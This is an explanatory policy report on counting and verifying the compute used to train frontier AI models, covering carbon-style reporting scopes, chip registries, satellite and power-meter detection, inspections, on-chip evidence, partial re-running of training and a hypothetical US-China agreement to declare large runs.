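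Developers should assign the number before training starts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that engineers can often recreate the history of ordinary software by rebuilding it, but that training has random elements and won't produce exactly the same model twice. The original record is therefore the only authoritative account of how the model was made.

The EU already asks for some of this information in the public summaries that model providers must publish about their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes checking whether a summary's identifiers point to a single model and whether it names the model that a fine-tuned version came from. Those fields could also link compute reports. Developers could go further and give the run's number to their cloud providers, though none of these works proposes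 this. A cloud provider could then include the number on its bill and in its report to the government without knowing anything about the model.

### Who enters the figure, and in which column

Even a common number doesn't settle which figure enters the total. The developer should normally be responsible for reporting that figure, because only the developer knows about all three groups of chips. Officials would use the providers' and countries' figures as checks, without adding them to the total. If the developer is abroad and doesn't report, the providers' figures could be used instead, with a note that they may be incomplete. Partners in a formal collaboration would file one report, which fits Casper and colleagues' proposal to treat them as a single developer.

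McKernon and colleagues also suggest that one country could recognise a registration made in another, which would spare developers filing the same information repeatedly. But two national registers might then list the same model, and anyone combining the registers would need the common number to spot the duplicate.

Capacity and use belong in separate columns. The chips in the ledger had the capacity for 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP but ran at 40% utilisation, so they performed 1.2 × 10^26. If the three countries reported capacity while everyone else reported use, the sum of all reports would rise from 3.3 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

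*Thomson* (2026), a report on two models trained with Nvidia B200s, gives both figures. The chips used for the larger model could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, and the developers estimate that training used 4.6 × 10^23. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout, instead of using a measured value for each stage, would have more than halved their estimate. A report should therefore also describe where its figure comes from. *SLDBench v2* found a dataset in which the column labelled as the cost in FLOP contained the number of parameters.

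### Making the accounts agree

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for a compute accounting standard. It points out that a company can use several banks and still combine its income and spending in one set of books, because accounting rules are standard. Compute has no such rules, and even divisions of the same company sometimes keep different records. CSET suggests that providers issue usage reports in a standard format and that bodies such as NIST and ISO develop the standard with industry.

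Standard reports would make it possible to reconcile the accounts, meaning to explain every difference between them. Heim and colleagues want to use providers' records to validate what developers report. *Keep the Future Human* would have developers register runs above 10^25 FLOP with the same US agency that receives the hardware custodians' totals. For one provider and one customer, the basic equation would be:

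capacity rented = compute used in numbered runs + other use + unused capacity

Provider A rented out capacity for 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer reports using 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP for its numbered run and nothing for other work, so the remaining 0.75 × 10^26 should be unused capacity. That implies 40% utilisation, which is plausible. If each entry also listed the location of the chips and the headquarters of their owner, national totals could be reconciled too, although none of these proposals goes that far. Officials could then assign compute to countries by either location or headquarters, and the combined total for the three countries would still be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

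The accounts will never match exactly. McKernon and colleagues would require compute figures to be accurate to within 10%, but the European Commission allows 30%. With a 30% margin, an honest developer could report anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP for this run. A provider that measures activity on the chips may also count repeated calculations that the developer leaves out. Comparing the accounts is therefore more useful for finding a missing provider or a duplicated entry than for settling whether a run is slightly above a threshold. A large difference may also indicate a false report.

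### The comparison with carbon accounting

Governments and companies have dealt with similar problems in greenhouse gas accounting for decades. Under the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a national inventory covers emissions from the country's territory, including offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Researchers also calculate consumption-based inventories, which add the emissions from making a country's imports and subtract those from making its exports. A country that imports many manufactured goods usually has higher emissions by this method. The two methods give the same world total if every country uses the same one and the data are complete, as they do for countries X, Y and Z.

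Some emissions don't fit well into either scheme. Countries leave emissions from international flight and shipping fuel out of their national totals but report them separately, so that they are still recorded. A compute register could also have a separate entry for chips whose owner or location is in dispute.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for companies, divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products. A power station's scope 1 emissions are also part of its customers' scope 2. The Protocol accepts this overlap but defines scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies don't report the same emissions within the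 same scope.

This idea would work well for compute. Scope 1 would cover computation on a company's own chips, scope 2 computation on rented chips, and scope 3 the training of models the company got from others.

| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scopes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Provider A | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Provider B | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Adding up scope 1 for all the companies gives the real total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's scopes 1 and 2 add up to the same figure, which is the one to compare with a threshold for the run. Only the bottom right figure is meaningless, as the column headings make fairly clear. Scope 3 would hold inherited compute, which officials need to judge a model but should leave out of a sum.

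Under Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement, a country that buys an emission reduction from another can count it towards its own climate target. The seller must then make a "corresponding adjustment", adding the same amount back to its own emissions balance so that only the buyer claims the reduction. Countries could do the same with rented compute, with Y subtracting 0.4 from its total when X adds 0.4 for its developer.

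The adjustment would suit a cap on how much compute each country's companies may use. It would be misleading in a register of where chips are, because the chips stay in Y and only Y's government can easily inspect them or switch them off, so Y should also keep the unadjusted figure. The adjustment would also require both governments to know about the rental, which they might not. In carbon trading they do know, because both have to authorise the transfer.

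The comparison with carbon emissions is weakest on the purpose of the total. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a million small sources do as much harm as one large source with the same total emissions. A thousand separate training runs of 10^23 FLOP each add up to 10^26 FLOP, but they produce a thousand small models, none of which is likely to be as capable as one model trained with all 10^26 FLOP.

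A small gap in the accounts can therefore be much more serious for compute than for carbon. If a carbon inventory misses 1% of emissions, it misses about 1% of the harm. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The run in the ledger is about 0.6% of that, so a record of the company's compute that was accurate to within 1% could leave out the entire run.

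## How can a reported figure be checked?

Comparing two sets of accounts exposes a false figure only if someone independent kept one of them. A developer that owns its data centre keeps both sets and can make them agree. In that case, an official needs evidence from another source, and the best source depends on who made the report.

| Who reports | Possible false statement | Evidence that could contradict it |
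|---|---|---|
| Developer, on one run | "The run took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP" (it took 1.2 × 10^26) | Provider's records, logs on the chips, re-running parts of the training |
| Developer, on the whole company | "We did no other large training" | Chip sales, inspections, staff |
| Provider | "No customer rented enough chips for a large run" | Chip sales, electricity use, customers' own reports |
| Country | "We have 50,000 advanced chips" | Exporters' records, satellite images, inspections |

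Officials have to confirm the size of any run that a developer declares and, separately, show that nobody has done a large run without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), splits the second task into accounting for the computing in every known data centre and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Reports on individual runs don't help much with the second task, because a list of declared runs looks the same whether or not someone has left one out.

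### Which methods are ready?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each on a four-level scale, and different versions of some mechanisms have different ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Billing records, trade data, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
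| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software that locates chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

A government regulating its own companies can rely mostly on methods that are ready or nearly ready. A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence, and most of the methods that could provide it are the least mature, with physical inspection the main exception. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Governments may have less power to demand them by then, because that power depends on a few companies making nearly all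 advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, this concentration erodes between about 2032 and 2036.

The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature. Chip companies and intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

### Chip records and satellite images

Sales and import records show how many chips a company or country has received. These records already exist, and they reveal little confidential information about a company beyond how much it buys.

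The public data available for checking a reported figure are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it was not meant to include smaller sites.

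Response times could help to verify where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method would help to find chips that have left Malaysia, for example, without revealing what they compute.

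Satellites can find undeclared data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

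In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis. But a site at that limit is already large enough for a major training run. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. A satellite search would probably miss 1,000 H100s, which reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

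Satellites can observe a building without the permission of the country it is in, but they show only the outside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, under which each side used its own means of surveillance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity records measure how much energy a site uses, which is only loosely related to how many operations its chips perform. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.4 trillion per watt. The newer B200 has a peak rate of about 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, or 2.25 trillion per watt. The type of chip alone changes an estimate of operations from electricity use by a factor of 1.6.

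Cooling, networking and other equipment also use electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kilowatt for each H100, while xAI's Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If the chips themselves draw 700 watts, they account for between 47% and 70% of the total. The full estimate is:

compute ≈ site power × share used by the chips × FLOP/s per watt × utilisation × time

Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts for 90 days.

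| Chips | Share of power used by the chips | Utilisation | Compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50% | 20% | 0.55 |
| H100 | 50% | 40% | 1.10 |
| B200 | 50% | 40% | 1.75 |
| B200 | 70% | 45% | 2.76 |

The same meter reading is consistent with estimates that differ by a factor of five, and the range includes the 10^26 threshold. If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers, the top of the range doubles. The formula also assumes the chips draw their full rated power, which they may not. An official who knows from import records that the site has only H100s can rule out the two higher estimates.

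A power meter is more useful for ruling out a large run. A site that drew 2.5 megawatts for 90 days could not have reached 10^26 FLOP with B200s, even if all the power had gone to chips running at their full 8-bit rate. More efficient chips could reach that total with less power, so the cutoff would be lower.

Meter readings can also point to sites that deserve a closer look, because data centres use electricity steadily day and night, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them much larger than 10 megawatts. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

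In April 2026, Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The study of whole-building meters described earlier has since reported a rate of 1% on simulated data. Monthly readings reveal little about what a company is doing, but this kind of detection needs second-by-second readings, which reveal more.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Cloud providers' billing records already put an upper limit on how much compute a customer's training run could have used. But most dishonest developers would report too little, and an upper limit can't disprove a figure below it. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reports half of that can say that its chips ran inefficiently or did other work.

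To test that answer, an official has to know how the remaining chip-hours were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having data centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours did not go into a large training run.

An operator running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days performs 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. To show that none of this was an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, the operator has to account for more than two-thirds of the chip-hours. If the chips could have run at their full 16-bit rate during the unexplained hours, the share rises to 87%. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to account for at least 97%, or 99% at the full rate.

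Entries in the register may be false, so officials still need a way to check a sample of them. Workload classifiers could help, although they fairly often misclassify the best-disguised workloads.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers making some chips unable to join a large run. The operator would divide them into small groups linked by connections too slow for training one model together. This safeguard weakens every year because of training methods that need far less communication. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing.

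### Inspectors

An inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers against the register. This immediately exposes a false chip count but doesn't show what a chip was computing last month. Inspectors may also see how a company has arranged its machines, which could be a trade secret. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests removing the storage from selected servers and taking it to a neutral site, so that inspectors don't have to enter the data centre.

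Ansari rates inspection as ready now but labour-intensive, and occasional visits can't provide continuous monitoring. Under the strictest proposals, inspectors would have permanent access to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that adds tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running of declared work. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this system to prevent violations inside monitored sites, largely because cutting the power is a reliable last resort. They didn't consider the legal and commercial objections, which would be substantial.

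### Chips that record their own use

Shavit proposes that chips keep evidence for inspectors to collect later. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. After an inspector read the hash, the developer would have to supply the matching data and a record of the training that led to it. The random timing would prevent the developer from swapping in a harmless model just before each copy.

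Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips, because a large run uses many of them. A simplified version of Shavit's formula, which slightly overestimates the number when the run uses a large share of the chips, is:

inspections per period ≈ ln(1 / (1 − p)) ÷ (share of chips in the run × chance that such a chip saved evidence)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 49,000 of them for 30 days, which at Shavit's assumed rate gives 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip saves evidence once every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved some by the end. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to check 2.3 ÷ (0.49 × 0.95), or about five chips per month, where 2.3 is −ln(1 − 0.9).

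Inspectors have to check many more chips if the run uses a smaller share of them. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit also considers sampling the whole world's stock. To detect a run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

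None of these methods works on today's chips without further development. Nvidia designed the H100's existing counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them usable with a cooperative provider but weak against a hostile one. A stronger design puts the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari, nobody had built that design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

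A government could probably defeat the protection on a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands one at a time would be impractical. A greater danger is that someone adds a flaw during design or manufacturing, since every chip in the production run would then have it. Ansari concludes that the realistic standard is for tampering to leave evidence, even if the hardware can't always prevent it.

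Monitoring a data centre's cables avoids having to trust its AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. The other country's inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where it is checked. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

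The device would make it difficult to get the results of a hidden run out without leaving a trace, provided that guards also stopped people from carrying out hard drives or laying another cable. It wouldn't prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

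### Re-running part of the training

The most direct check on a declared run is to repeat part of it. Shavit argues that inspectors can't repeat all of it because the developer won't hand over its data and model, the check would take as much compute as the original run, and the same training doesn't give exactly the same result twice.

To let inspectors check a reported figure, the developer would save its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose some of the intervals between saved versions and repeat the recorded training on a computer both sides trust, to check that it leads from one version to the next. The chance of missing a false interval depends on how many they check. If 50 of 1,000 intervals are false, checking 60 at random finds at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the test detects every false interval checked. For a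 run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, repeating 60 intervals would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or three weeks on 10,000 H100s.

A developer that left a fifth of its training out of the record could hide the omission between two saved versions of the model, where it might appear as a single unusually large change. A random sample of 60 intervals would include that one only 6% of the time. Inspectors would do better to check the largest changes first, or to compare the record with copies of the model that the chips saved at random moments. Some of those copies would come from the missing training and match nothing in the developer's record.

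Ansari rates proof of training as requiring R&D, because current methods are not provably secure and nobody has a version that works at frontier scale. Baker and colleagues also list a central unsolved problem, which is that developers might design code and data specifically to pass a partial re-run.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

Re-running training can confirm a declared figure quite precisely, but it can't detect a run that inspectors don't know about. Sampling chips can detect such a run, but only if the chips used for it are on the list inspectors sample from. If a company leaves 49,000 chips off the list and trains on those, inspectors can check every other chip it owns and find no sign of the run.

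A world inventory of chips has to be almost complete to rule out a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP. Performing that many FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which is 0.04% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data. If all those chips were like H100s, an inventory could include 99.96% of them and still miss enough for one such run. Reports on training runs won't reveal the missing chips, because a developer that hides a run will also leave out the chips it used.

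New chips are much easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the processors' circuits. Governments could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. This wouldn't locate chips already sold, so a register has to begin by asking owners to declare their chips and searching for any they omit.

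Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for sites is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. If nobody is trying to hide, officials can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

People may be the best source of evidence about hidden sites. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These methods need little new technology, and the EU has extended its whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the AI Act. But nobody can reliably estimate their error rates. They depend on how many people know about a run, which may be few at a small site, and on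 how loyal those people are.

### A US-China agreement to declare large runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, uses as a reference case a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and ban undeclared ones. Each country would legally require its AI companies, cloud providers and data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive limited reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access if the evidence suggested a violation.

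The agreement would ensure that each country had warning of what the other was doing, without limiting how much either trained. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that did expect this would have little reason to join.

Daley argues that even with willing governments, better assurance tends to expose more secrets. Inspectors who want to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The same data centre may also be used for intelligence analysis and military work, so the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even summary figures might reveal the pace of a company's experiments to a rival who combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival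 could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

A country that fears spying will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then demand more intrusive checks, making the fear of spying worse. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

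Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing countries or companies to reveal confidential information. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how this might work. As with the device on the cables, inspectors first receive only hashes. They choose a random subset, and the operator enters the underlying records into a secure facility. The facility then gives an answer in a format agreed beforehand, which could be as short as a yes or no on whether a run exceeded the threshold.

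If such a facility works as intended, it should protect code, training data and models fairly well. It does less to hide when and how much a company trains, but the two countries have already agreed to share some of that information for large declared runs. Military work in the same building is harder to accommodate because the operator must also account for those chip-hours. A government could move the military work to a separate site, but inspectors would then have to rule out an undeclared run there.

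Daley proposes "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate the fact that matters for compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead gives the United States and China all the information that its technical body receives. Each country then depends less on the technical body's judgement but has more opportunity to spy. According to Daley, recent research has reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

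Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other country to respond. In Shavit's example, they may not catch a run until as late as 30 days after it ends, when the developer could already have copied the model to other countries. Shavit proposes looking for runs at a fraction of the threshold and sampling chips continuously. Looking for runs a quarter of the size takes about four times as many inspections, and each one gives inspectors more of the access that Daley expects governments to resist.
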